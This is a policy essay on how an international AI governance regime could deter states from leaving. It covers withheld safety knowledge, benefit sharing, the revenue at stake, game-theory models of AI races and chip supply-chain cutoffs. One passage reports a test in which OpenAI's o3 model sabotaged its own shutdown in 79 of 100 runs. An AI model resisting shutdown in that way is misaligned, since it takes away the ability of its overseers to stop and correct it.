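Early warning of weaknesses may be the most valuable of these benefits, and AI is making it more valuable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A government that hears about a flaw privately can protect its own systems before attackers see the fix, but if it has to wait for the public announcement, it would have much less time, and possibly none.

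How much a leaver would lose depends on how much sensitive information members actually share, and governments tend to guard it closely, even from allies.

### Benefit sharing

Some proposals also promise members a share of what AI produces. The agency Belfield describes would supervise AI and promote access to it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which works on the same draft agreement as Scher and colleagues, suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay more of the cost of monitoring.

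Members can share benefits by providing money, subsidised computing, technology or access to models. They can stop providing most of these when a state leaves, but they can't take back everything they have already given.

| Benefit | What members can stop | What the leaver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Money from a shared fund | Future payments | Whatever it has bought |
| Computing in a member's data centre | All of it, at once | Finished work |
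| Donated chips | Replacements and perhaps repairs | The chips, until they fail |
| Access to hosted models | All of it, at once | Software and answers the models produced |
| Model weights | New versions | The weights, permanently |
| Training and technical know-how | Further help | Its engineers' skills |

A poor country that left would keep most of the benefits that matter most to its long-term development, such as trained engineers. India kept building reactors based on a Canadian design after Canada ended its help. Donated chips are a partial exception, because MIRI's draft would require a departing state to help disable its large chip clusters over 12 months. This would work only if the state cooperated or other governments forced it to.

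Here is an example with invented numbers. A poor country spends $20 million a year of its own money on AI for schools, clinics and farms. The regime gives it another $40 million, mostly as computing and access to hosted models. If it left, its AI budget would fall by two-thirds. It would gain very little, since it could not afford to train a forbidden model. Unless it could find another donor, it would have a strong reason to stay.

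For a state whose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI, the same $40 million would equal 0.04% of that spending. Such a state would probably pay into the fund rather than receive money from it. If it contributed $500 million a year, leaving would save it that amount, so benefit sharing would make leaving slightly cheaper, though the state might still value the influence over poorer countries that its payments bought.

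Benefit sharing is least effective at keeping states with large numbers of chips in the regime, and those are the states whose exit members have most reason to fear. It could still keep a large group of poorer countries in, which would make it harder for companies to move forbidden work to places without inspectors.

The poorer countries may also be able to get AI from another supplier. China and the United States compete to supply AI abroad, so if either were outside the regime, it could offer a departing country its own models and computing power. The country's loss would then be the difference between what the regime provided and what the outside supplier offered.

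### Would members really withhold safety knowledge?

A threat to withhold safety knowledge has a weakness, because if a state leaves to build a more powerful model, the remaining members have every reason to want that model to be safe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that one careless project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution of every state inside it. If so, a government that hid a useful safety method from the leaver would endanger its own people.

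Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leaver's project has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the members $5 trillion, and that the members' safety methods would cut that chance to 1%. Withholding the methods would then cost the members $50 billion on average. The leaver would suffer from an accident too, but a government that has left to build such a model probably thinks the risk is tiny, so the threat of losing the methods may do little to deter it.

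Withholding benefits makes even less sense after a state has left, because it can no longer persuade that state to stay. The members' only remaining motive would be to deter others from leaving.

Governments have usually shared basic safety information with their rivals. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they drew up a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. India joined it while most exporters were refusing to sell India reactors. The United States set up its AI incident channel with China while denying China the best American chips. Both governments evidently thought a misunderstanding about a dangerous AI system would hurt them more than the information would help the other side.

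However, a leaver with better safety methods might feel confident enough to build something riskier, which would offset some of the benefit of sharing them. The MIRI team also believes that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. On that view, sharing today's methods would leave most of the danger in place, and members should focus on stopping the leaver's project.

Safety knowledge can also be dangerous. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army. A detailed test for cyber capabilities can show how to bring them out, and a list of unrepaired software flaws shows attackers what to target. The MIRI draft would forbid members to publish or teach anything that enables banned research anywhere, which could cover some safety work. Members would have good reason to keep such material from a state they no longer trusted, so a threat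 to withhold it would be credible. But if they already suspected that the state might leave, they would probably have shared little of this material with it while it was a member.

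## What would a state gain by leaving?

When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it gained the freedom to build nationwide missile defences. That mattered to the Pentagon, but hardly anyone besides its contractors stood to profit. An AI governance regime could limit a technology that earns two American companies more than $100 billion a year, so investors and ordinary businesses might want the state to leave as much as the defence ministry does.

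How much a state would gain depends mainly on what the regime forbids and on whether its rivals respond by dropping their own limits.

### The commercial value of unconstrained AI

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of the year and August (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026).

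That pace may not last. OpenAI's rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Its operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million on $17 billion of quarterly revenue (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026).

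Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its yearly revenue, so investors are paying mostly for future growth. The company has also committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with half due by the end of 2030. A limit on training could leave it paying for computing power it had less use for, so its shareholders and suppliers would care a great deal whether the United States stayed in the regime.

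The two companies' combined $131 billion is only about 0.4% of the country's economy of more than $30 trillion. One extra percentage point of economic growth would be worth over $300 billion a year, so a government should care more about what AI does for other businesses than about AI companies' own sales.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of that wider effect, and predictions vary so widely that a finance ministry could justify almost any figure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Economic growth might speed up by a similar amount if physical resources allowed it. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through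 procurement and production.

A company can also gain much more than its country does. Suppose leaving the regime lets one AI company sell an extra $20 billion of services a year. If customers would otherwise have spent $8 billion of that with other companies in the same country, and chip imports rise by $7 billion, the country's output grows by only $5 billion. You and Bye combine OpenAI and Anthropic for a similar reason, since some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI.

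A state also has to consider effects that a company can ignore. Businesses that use a better model may gain far more from it than they pay. But if a model caused a disaster, the public would bear most of the harm, while the company's shareholders could lose no more than they had invested.

AI companies might not all lobby to leave, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that the leaders of the American industry don't want anyone to govern them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has also favoured coordinating to slow down. A joint limit is easier for companies to support because it would also hold back their competitors. They might change their minds if they thought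 foreign companies were cheating.

### Stricter limits make leaving more tempting

A regime that only required testing and reporting would cost a state's AI industry little, because companies could still build and sell whatever passed the tests. A cap on training would cost it much more. The example below uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars, for a country whose AI companies earn $100 billion in revenue this year and would double that every year without a regime.

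| Regime | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Revenue forgone over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Testing and reporting, which delay growth by a month | 189 | 378 | 755 | About 80 |
| A cap that rises in steps, so revenue grows 50% a year | 150 | 225 | 338 | About 690 |
| A freeze, so revenue grows 10% a year as more people use existing models | 110 | 121 | 133 | About 1,040 |

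Escaping the freeze would be worth about 13 times as much to these companies as escaping the testing rules, before counting the chips they would lose. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that their revenue would have kept doubling. If it would have flattened anyway, as OpenAI's has lately, they would lose very little revenue under a freeze.

Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies could keep selling current AI models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the halt might last for decades, and the revenue they lost would probably grow every year.

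A strict regime, such as a freeze, can fail if a single capable state leaves and builds what the others have agreed not to build, so it needs strong deterrents to leaving more than a testing regime does. It also gives members the most to gain by leaving. A testing regime could probably manage with weak penalties, because its members would have little reason to leave.

Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures that require little sacrifice. Governments might stay through those stages and leave once the real limits took effect. A few early years without withdrawals would therefore be weak evidence that members would stay under a freeze.

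A state that left a freeze might also gain quickly, because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that others might have little time to stop it from building superintelligence. If members scrapped their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. For comparison, the United States installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska two years after it left the ABM Treaty.

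A country with few chips and no leading AI developer would gain much less. Its best hope of profit might be to host foreign companies that wanted to escape the limits at home. Those companies would have to bring chips with them, which the regime's members would try to prevent.

### Could a short lead become permanent?

A defence ministry might want to leave mainly for military advantage. In most military technologies, a lead of a few months is worth little because rivals soon catch up. Some people think AI is different and that a short lead could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as a state's ability to get its way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

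The argument relies on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B, and research in each state speeds up once its AI reaches a certain level. B still reaches every level six months after A. But if research is running ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's pace. A could then try to use its much better AI to stop B from catching up.

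Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him and describes how the leader might, for example, use cyberattacks to disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues mention other fears, including that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear strike.

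There are several reasons to doubt this. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's AI but not one whose AI was only slightly behind. Wars may also still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build however clever the designer is. A rival that expected to fall behind might sabotage the leader's project or attack it with missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

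Large advantages in money and chips have not produced a lasting lead in AI so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had far more chips than China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Chinese models still stayed within months of American ones. But AI did little of the research in those years, so this record is a weaker guide to a period when AI does most of the research.

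Even if a lasting lead is possible, leaving a treaty may be a poor way to get one. A state that gives notice warns its rivals that a race is about to begin, and they can use the notice period to prepare.

### Leaving frees rivals too

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model to examine whether two great powers would keep to an AI agreement. The paper is about a proposed component for AI chips that could prove how someone had used a chip or block forbidden work, but the reasoning also applies to other AI agreements.

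In the model, each power can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side discovers a breach, both sides race to develop AI. The race ends either with one side dominating the other or with a catastrophe that ruins both, such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI.

Aarne and Petrie give each side's position under the agreement a value of 1, and count both losing the race and catastrophe as 0. For the side that breaks the agreement first, the expected value is:

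> value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after moving first

A state gains by breaking the agreement if the value it places on winning, multiplied by its chance of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is above 1, the value of keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state might value winning at 1.5 and expect at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the state would then gain only if its chance of winning were above 74%. They think a state would rarely have such good odds if inspectors could quickly catch it cheating, because the other side would soon be racing too.

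Aarne and Petrie meant their formula for secret cheating, but it also applies to a state that leaves openly. That state's chance of winning should usually be lower than a secret cheater's, because its rivals know about the exit from the start.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. A values its position under the agreement at 1 and winning at 2, and it has a 60% chance of winning if it leaves first. If A sees no danger of catastrophe, leaving is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so A should leave. If A believes the danger is 10%, leaving is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and A should still leave. At 20%, leaving is worth 0.96, and A should stay. The break-even point is about 17%.

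The table shows how that point changes under other assumptions. A gains from leaving only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below the figure given.

| Chance of winning after leaving first | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never pays | Never pays | 33% |
| 60% | Never pays | 17% | 44% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% | 63% |

Even a state certain to win should stay in the regime if the danger is high enough. The threshold is 1 − 1/(value of winning), or 33% if winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/(value of winning), or 67% in this example, which does not follow from their formula.

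Experts' estimates of the danger are close to some of these break-even points. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15%, state A would gain very slightly by leaving, getting 1.02 against 1 for staying. Two advisers whose risk estimates differed by only a few percentage points could give A's government opposite advice.

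The answer also changes if losing and catastrophe are not equally bad. Aarne and Petrie admit that a government would probably rather be conquered by other humans than see AI destroy everyone. If losing is worth 0.4 to A instead of 0, the break-even danger rises from 17% to 26%, so leaving becomes more attractive. If losing stays at 0 but catastrophe counts as −2, the break-even danger falls to about 6%. Roussel and colleagues put most weight on how bad catastrophe would be. In their two-state model, pausing becomes the selfish choice once a state sees losing control of AI as bad enough compared with the prize for winning.

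### How much mistrust can an agreement survive?

So far the example assumes that B will stay if A does. Suppose instead that A suspects B of planning to leave, and that whoever leaves first has the 60% chance of winning. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, staying is worth 1 to A if B also stays, but only 0.64 if B leaves. Leaving first is worth 0.96. A should therefore leave if it thinks the chance of B leaving is more than about 11%.

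If both states put the danger of catastrophe at 30%, A can tolerate up to a 36% chance that B will leave. Fear of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable, but an agreement that looks stable can still collapse if one state moderately suspects that the other will leave.

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are almost level, because a small advantage could decide the outcome. When one state is far ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing. Aarne and Petrie worry more about the leader, because it is more likely to win. They disagree partly because Roussel and colleagues assume the leader can slow down for safety and still win, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume that an agreement preserves the existing balance of power.

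What a state would gain by leaving also depends on how the agreement is enforced. If members rely on inspections and keep ordinary chips, they can all start racing as soon as one of them leaves. That limits the leaver's head start but could make the race faster and more dangerous. If controls built into the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way round them could get far ahead while its rivals' chips remained locked. A state without such a workaround would have to build new, unrestricted chips first, which would give the others time to respond.

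### The dispute over whether leaving would pay

Scher and colleagues think leaders who accept the danger of superintelligence would have little to gain by leaving. They believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments to halt development. In the example's terms, they treat catastrophe as so much worse than losing that hardly any prize would justify the risk. The United States took no comparable risk when it left the ABM Treaty, because its interceptors could not escape its control.

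This argument works only while leaders believe in the danger. A new government might decide that its predecessor had exaggerated the danger, and if the freeze had succeeded, there would be no disasters to prove otherwise. Scher and colleagues also recognise that a leader might fear that another country was secretly building superintelligence, and might weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it first.

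Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat that fear as close to a certainty. They argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would force companies in the United States to comply. They say China would also benefit from any slowdown because it is behind in leading models and chips. They doubt that inspections would help, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as historical examples.

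If they are right about China, the example should instead assume that B will race whatever A does. A then has a 40% chance of winning if it waits and a 60% chance if it leaves first. Danger lowers the value of both choices by the same proportion, so leaving is better however high the danger is.

However, that conclusion assumes that one state racing in secret is as dangerous as two racing openly. Suppose a lone secret project had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Staying would then be better for A if an open race raised that chance above 40%. That is a large difference, but a secret project would have less pressure to hurry if its rivals were not racing.

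Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as quickly as possible and to deny China chips, cloud computing and chipmaking technology. Their own evidence makes this plan look doubtful. They argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, pointing to smuggled Nvidia chips and Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips through cloud services. But the American lead they want to protect depends on the controls that these practices get around. They cite other researchers' estimates that the American and allied hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think it could reach ten only with proper controls.

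Dodge and Hochberg also say little about the danger of moving fast. Their article describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They call it incredibly important to control the spread of such technology, but they never estimate how likely a disaster would be if the United States sped up.

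Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that an American race could provoke it into starting. If they are right, an American government that left an AI regime to get ahead of China would create much of the competition it feared.

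## Would the states that control the chip supply stay in and enforce a cutoff?

The United States could impose most of a chip cutoff on a small importing country by itself, but cutting off China would require several governments to give up sales for years. A cutoff of the United States is very hard to imagine, because American companies design the best AI chips and American export rules apply to the foreign factories that make them.

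### Who controls each step

For most steps in making an advanced AI chip, the world relies on one or two countries. The times below are rough estimates of how long it would take to replace those countries' supply, based on how long companies have taken to build similar capacity before.

| Step | Who controls it | Could one state block it alone? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the best AI chips | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google) | Yes | Weaker designs at once, equal ones in several years |
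| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Yes | 5 to 15 years |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | Mainly Japan | Partly | Months to a few years |
| Fabrication | Mainly Taiwan (TSMC) | Almost | 4 to 5 years |
| High-speed memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) and the United States (Micron) | Not completely | 2 to 4 years |
| Gallium and some rare earths | China | Yes, for a time | Several years |

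Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. No other company makes machines as advanced as ASML's best (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). ASML delivered the first prototypes of these machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built their own prototype, and that people close to the project expected it to produce working chips around 2030.

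Fabrication also takes years to move. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan paid for new sources of these minerals, but more than ten years later it still bought around 60% of its rare earths from China.

These steps also differ in how quickly a stoppage would hurt. If Taiwan stopped making AI chips, the supply of new ones would run out within months. If the Netherlands stopped selling machines, chipmakers could keep using their existing ones for years, as long as ASML kept repairing them.

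A supply chain like this is harder to get round than the nuclear fuel market was. Suppose four states each have an independent 30% chance of breaking a cutoff by supplying the state that left. If all four sell the same product, such as reactor fuel, the cutoff holds only if none of them breaks it, which has a 24% chance (0.7⁴). If each controls a different step in making chips, a leaver with no chip industry of its own gets new chips only if all four break the cutoff, which has a less than 1% chance (0.3⁴).

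The real odds are less favourable, because governments influence one another and one defection could prompt the rest to defect. Also, the Dutch government decides where ASML's machines go, but not where TSMC sends the chips it makes with them. Taiwan and the United States are best placed to stop finished chips from reaching a particular country. TSMC ships most of the chips from Taiwan, and the foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

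The United States used this power against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before, but TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped deliveries in September.

Unlike most states that might leave the regime, China has its own chip designers, factories and memory makers. It needs outside help with only some steps of chip production, so a single supplier that kept selling to it could seriously weaken a cutoff.

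### Four possible leavers

| Leaver | Who could punish it | With what | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An importing state | The United States, almost alone | New chips, rented computing, hosted models | Smuggling, and customers too valuable to lose |
| China | The United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together | Older chips, memory, machine repairs, rented computing | Suppliers already withhold the best products, and China can retaliate |
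| The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan | Mainly the United States | American parts and software, finished AI chips, tariffs, military protection | Members need what the leaver makes |
| The United States | In theory, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together | Fabrication, memory, machines | They rely on American customers and protection |

The AI Diffusion Rule showed how Washington could ration chips to individual importing states. It set quotas for middle-tier countries, and a government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. They favoured using chips as leverage in this way, but warned that cutting off too many countries would give them a strong reason to help China build up its chip industry. China's industry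 would take years to help an importing state that left the regime, because Huawei's output is still small and Chinese companies want it for themselves.

Some importers could bargain their way out of a cutoff. The United Arab Emirates has money that American AI companies want, and Reuters reported in May 2025 that Washington had a preliminary deal to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. If the Emirates left a regime, American companies would lobby against losing such a customer. Washington might then seek an exemption for the Emirates, as it did for India when it persuaded the nuclear suppliers to resume trade.

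Unless the regime had lifted the existing export controls, a cutoff would have to target what China can still buy. That is still a lot. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk by barring the company from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill targets older machines because the Netherlands has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019.

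The ban on servicing would probably hurt China more than the ban on sales would, because it would affect machines its factories depend on now. But those factories also supply the rest of the world with simpler chips, and Gore-Langton warns that halting maintenance could stall a large part of global chip production.

China could also retaliate. In 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and within weeks carmakers around the world were running short. China has used its near-monopolies in critical minerals in the same way during its tariff war with the United States, as AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) notes.

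The minerals have already helped China regain access to American technology. China restricted exports of rare earths in April 2025, and the following month the United States told the leading makers of chip design software to stop selling to China. It lifted that ban in July, after China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. In a similar trade in November 2025, China suspended a much broader set of mineral controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. The United States might hold out longer over a Chinese project to build superintelligence than it did in a trade dispute, but its factories would still need the minerals.

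*A single supplier.* Suppose the Netherlands left the regime so that ASML could sell its best machines to China. ASML builds their light sources in San Diego and gets their mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so the United States and Germany could stop production by withholding these parts. But that would also stop deliveries to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which every member's chip supply depends on. It would make more sense for the United States to threaten ASML with penalties for each machine it shipped to China.

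Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that such pressure would work well. They think Washington has few tools to make Japan and the Netherlands cooperate, and that both could delay, refuse new restrictions or, at worst, lift existing ones. They also call broad use of the US foreign direct product rule risky. The rule might well stop ASML from exporting its machines, but the Dutch government would then be less willing to help the next time Washington asked.

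Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have their own weak points:

- **Japan** has already used its chip chemicals against another supplier. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened exports of three of them to South Korea. Korean companies found other sources and developed some of their own, and their chip production was barely interrupted. Japan might therefore find that it could not do other members much harm if they punished it for leaving.
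- **South Korea** is exposed through the large factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would end their standing permission to send American equipment there, and it later replaced this with yearly licences. It could refuse to renew them.
- **Taiwan** depends on American weapons for its defence against China, so it would be taking an extraordinary risk if it defied Washington.

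Taiwan may not be able to join. China claims the island and would object to its signing a treaty as a state, so the world's most important chip factories could lie outside a regime that included China. Members would then have to rely on Taiwan's own export rules and on American pressure. So far, Taiwan's rules have been in line with what the United States wants. In June 2025, for example, Taiwan added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers.

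Other countries could in principle cut off most of the United States' supply of new AI chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. But North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and American forces protect South Korea and Japan. Governments that depend on the United States in these ways are unlikely to cut it off for leaving an AI treaty. China could withhold minerals, and would presumably also drop its own limits on AI. Losing those limits would probably harm the United States more than any other consequence of leaving.

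### The American exit from the Iran deal

The United States has already left one agreement in which it controlled something everyone else needed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment, and the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions. In May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving, although UN inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China stayed.

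Washington restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that kept doing business with Iran. It could do this because most international trade and finance depends on dollars and therefore on American banks. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project in Iran worth almost $5 billion, which it had agreed to lead, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft ordered by Iran's national airline when the rest of the order collapsed.

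European governments tried to protect their trade with Iran. The EU made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions, but few companies were willing to risk losing access to the United States. France, Germany and Britain also created a payment company, INSTEX, to allow trade without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

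Leaving the deal did hurt the United States. Iran kept to the deal for another year and then began to exceed its limits. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The United States also lost the ability, which the deal gave every participant, to bring back UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises. When it tried to do so in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council objected, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure successfully in 2025.

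When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the members that stayed bore most of the commercial losses. The same could happen in an AI regime. If the United States left and the others kept their limits, Washington could require TSMC and ASML to serve American projects and refuse chips to any government that obstructed them. The remaining states would have more bargaining power than European governments had in 2018, because no single country controls the chip supply chain the way the United States controls the dollar. But to use that power, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to act together against their most powerful ally.

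### American policy has kept changing

Even if the United States stayed in a regime, other members could not be sure it would keep enforcing a cutoff. It has reversed its policy on selling chips to China several times since the start of 2025.

In April of that year the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to comply with it. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell its similar MI308 in China, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 there, with 25% going to the government. A new licensing policy followed in January 2026. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres tightened the controls again.

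Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that the revenue deal damaged Washington's credibility with the governments it needs most. American officials had spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales for security reasons. If companies could pay for exemptions from the same controls, those governments had reason to wonder whether the danger had ever been serious.

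But the loosening was limited. The H20 and MI308 were not leading chips, and Chatham House acknowledges that most restrictions on the best chips and equipment stayed in place. Still, the reversals suggest that a state thinking of leaving could hope for a deal with Washington on second-tier chips within a year or two, particularly if it had something to offer in return.

### What enforcement costs the allies

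American allies have enforced controls that cost them a lot of money, but they were slow to start. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, while new Dutch restrictions on ASML's machines took effect only in September 2023. Chinese factories used the time to stock up, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. If the members of an AI regime waited until a state had left before agreeing on a cutoff, that state would have a similar chance to stock up.

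The Netherlands is resisting the MATCH Act, a US bill that would extend the controls. Gore-Langton reports that roughly 20% of the revenue ASML expects in 2026 comes from the machines that the bill would restrict. The bill would give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026)). By June it had cleared a committee but had not passed Congress.

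In November the Dutch government told the news site Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then warned Congress in a letter that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said Europe's own controls were effective and there was "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026).

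None of them proposed lifting the controls already in place. The dispute is over how much more to give up and whether Washington or The Hague decides. This suggests that suppliers will keep accepting losses they have become used to, which would help a cutoff hold.

An AI regime could make those losses larger. Suppose China joined and the members lifted their controls in return. ASML, Nvidia and the Korean memory makers would build up sales in China, perhaps worth tens of billions of dollars a year. If China then left, the suppliers would have to give up all those sales at once. Giving China more to lose would therefore also give the suppliers a stronger reason not to enforce the cutoff.

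### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to organise its suppliers through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025. By mid-2026 the group included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The Netherlands joined in June, the same week its trade minister was in Washington to argue against the MATCH Act. It had waited to join alongside its European partners.

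Pax Silica now includes nearly every state that controls a step in the American-led chip chain, but its members have promised little. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration it signed is a political statement with no legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results beyond a training programme and a customs project in Panama.

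On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to identify sensitive technologies and work together to protect them. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), citing the US State Department, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Combs names the same ten in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) incorrectly gives the number as nine, citing the Financial Times.

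Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is on the list, so the declaration does not cover the most advanced lithography machines or most of the fabrication. Their absence may not mean much, because the signing took place at a retreat for the initiative's founders and the Netherlands had joined only five months earlier. The text calls on members to enforce their national rules more strongly and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. It does not oblige any signatory to stop selling to anyone and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

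Washington has also considered threatening countries with the loss of membership. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed another American statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in June (Reuters, via AsiaOne). The draft warned them that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not mention China, but an American official said that countries would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether or when the government would send it.

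The rival group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi launched in July. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement, according to another Global Times article, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

If the United States expelled Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan would lose its share in joint AI investment projects, few of which exist yet. Washington would lose a partner recruited for its minerals. The threat of expulsion is weak for now, but it would become more serious if Washington made access to chips depend on membership.

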